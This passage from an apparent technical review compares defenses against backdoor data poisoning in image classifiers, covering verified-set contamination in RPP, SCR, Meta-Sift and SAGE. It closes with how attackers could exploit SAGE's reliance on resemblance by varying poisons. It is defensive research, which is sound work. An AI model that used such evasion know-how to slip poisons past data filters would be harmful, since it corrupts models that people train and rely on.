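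The results are serious but vary more than the warning suggests. Only I-BAU had a contamination rate below 1%. Two other defenses had exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3%, and MW-Net had 20% and still did much better than no defense. Only the frequency detector is a filter in the usual sense. MNTD tests whether a finished model has a backdoor, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse repair models, and MW-Net gives training examples different weights. The direct evidence about filters therefore comes from one detector, tested on BadNets with one poisoned image in 100.

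The effect of a poison in the verified set probably depends on how the filter uses the set. With 100 verified images, RPP sets its threshold at the sixth-lowest score. Poisons have low scores, so one poison among the verified images would lower the threshold by only one place, and it would take about six to let most poisons through. SCR could be much more fragile, because it subtracts anything it can reproduce using the verified images. If one of them carries the trigger, SCR can use it to reproduce the trigger in other poisons, and the shift they share may disappear.

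A defender can't rely on manual inspection to keep the set clean. Professional annotators who checked small CIFAR-10 datasets for Zeng and colleagues missed over 86% of the correctly labelled poisons. They caught about 90% of the poisons with wrong labels, but they also flagged 9% of the clean images. If 1% of a dataset is correctly labelled poisons, a random sample of 100 images contains one on average, and an annotator would miss it about six times in seven.

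Choosing the examples that look least suspicious doesn't reliably beat choosing at random. Zeng and colleagues used several outlier scores to pick 100 images from the attacked class. When 10% of that class were Narcissus poisons, spectral scoring picked a set that was 94% clean, compared with 90% for random choice. But it did worse than random choice on feature-collision poisons and wrong labels. Early loss did worst on wrong labels, with 69% clean compared with 83% for random choice, because it treated low loss as suspicious and so favoured mislabelled images.

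Meta-Sift looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. The idea is that a model learns little about the attacker's alterations from clean data. Zeng and colleagues, who propose the method, report that it picked entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. A defender could use it to supply the trusted set for another filter.

SAGE takes a different approach and uses confirmed poisons as well as clean examples. Han and colleagues used two clean images per class and two poisons from the attack, 22 examples in all. A network trained on another dataset measures the similarity sᵢⱼ between each suspect image i and each verified example j. The score is a weighted vote:

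g(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

Here gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean example, and SAGE deletes images that score 0.5 or more. The scale τ, which SAGE learns in advance, controls how much extra weight the closest examples get. With τ = 13, an image has to be about 0.18 more similar to the two poisons than to the 20 clean examples to score 0.5 and be deleted.

The clean examples have to cover every class. In tests of three targeted attacks, SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when it had two clean examples per class. When the same number of examples was drawn at random, it deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images and needed about five confirmed poisons to catch as many of the remaining ones.

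Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE with mistakes in its verified set, but the formula roughly shows their effect. Suppose a poison closely resembles the two confirmed poisons and one wrongly verified as clean, and the other examples have almost no weight. Its score is 2/3, so SAGE still deletes it. With two such mistakes, the score is at most 1/2, and even a little weight from the other clean examples would make SAGE keep the poison. More confirmed poisons would make SAGE more tolerant of mistakes, but the defender has to find them first, and they have to resemble the ones still hidden. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit the need for resemblance by making the poisons more varied, though this would weaken each one somewhat.
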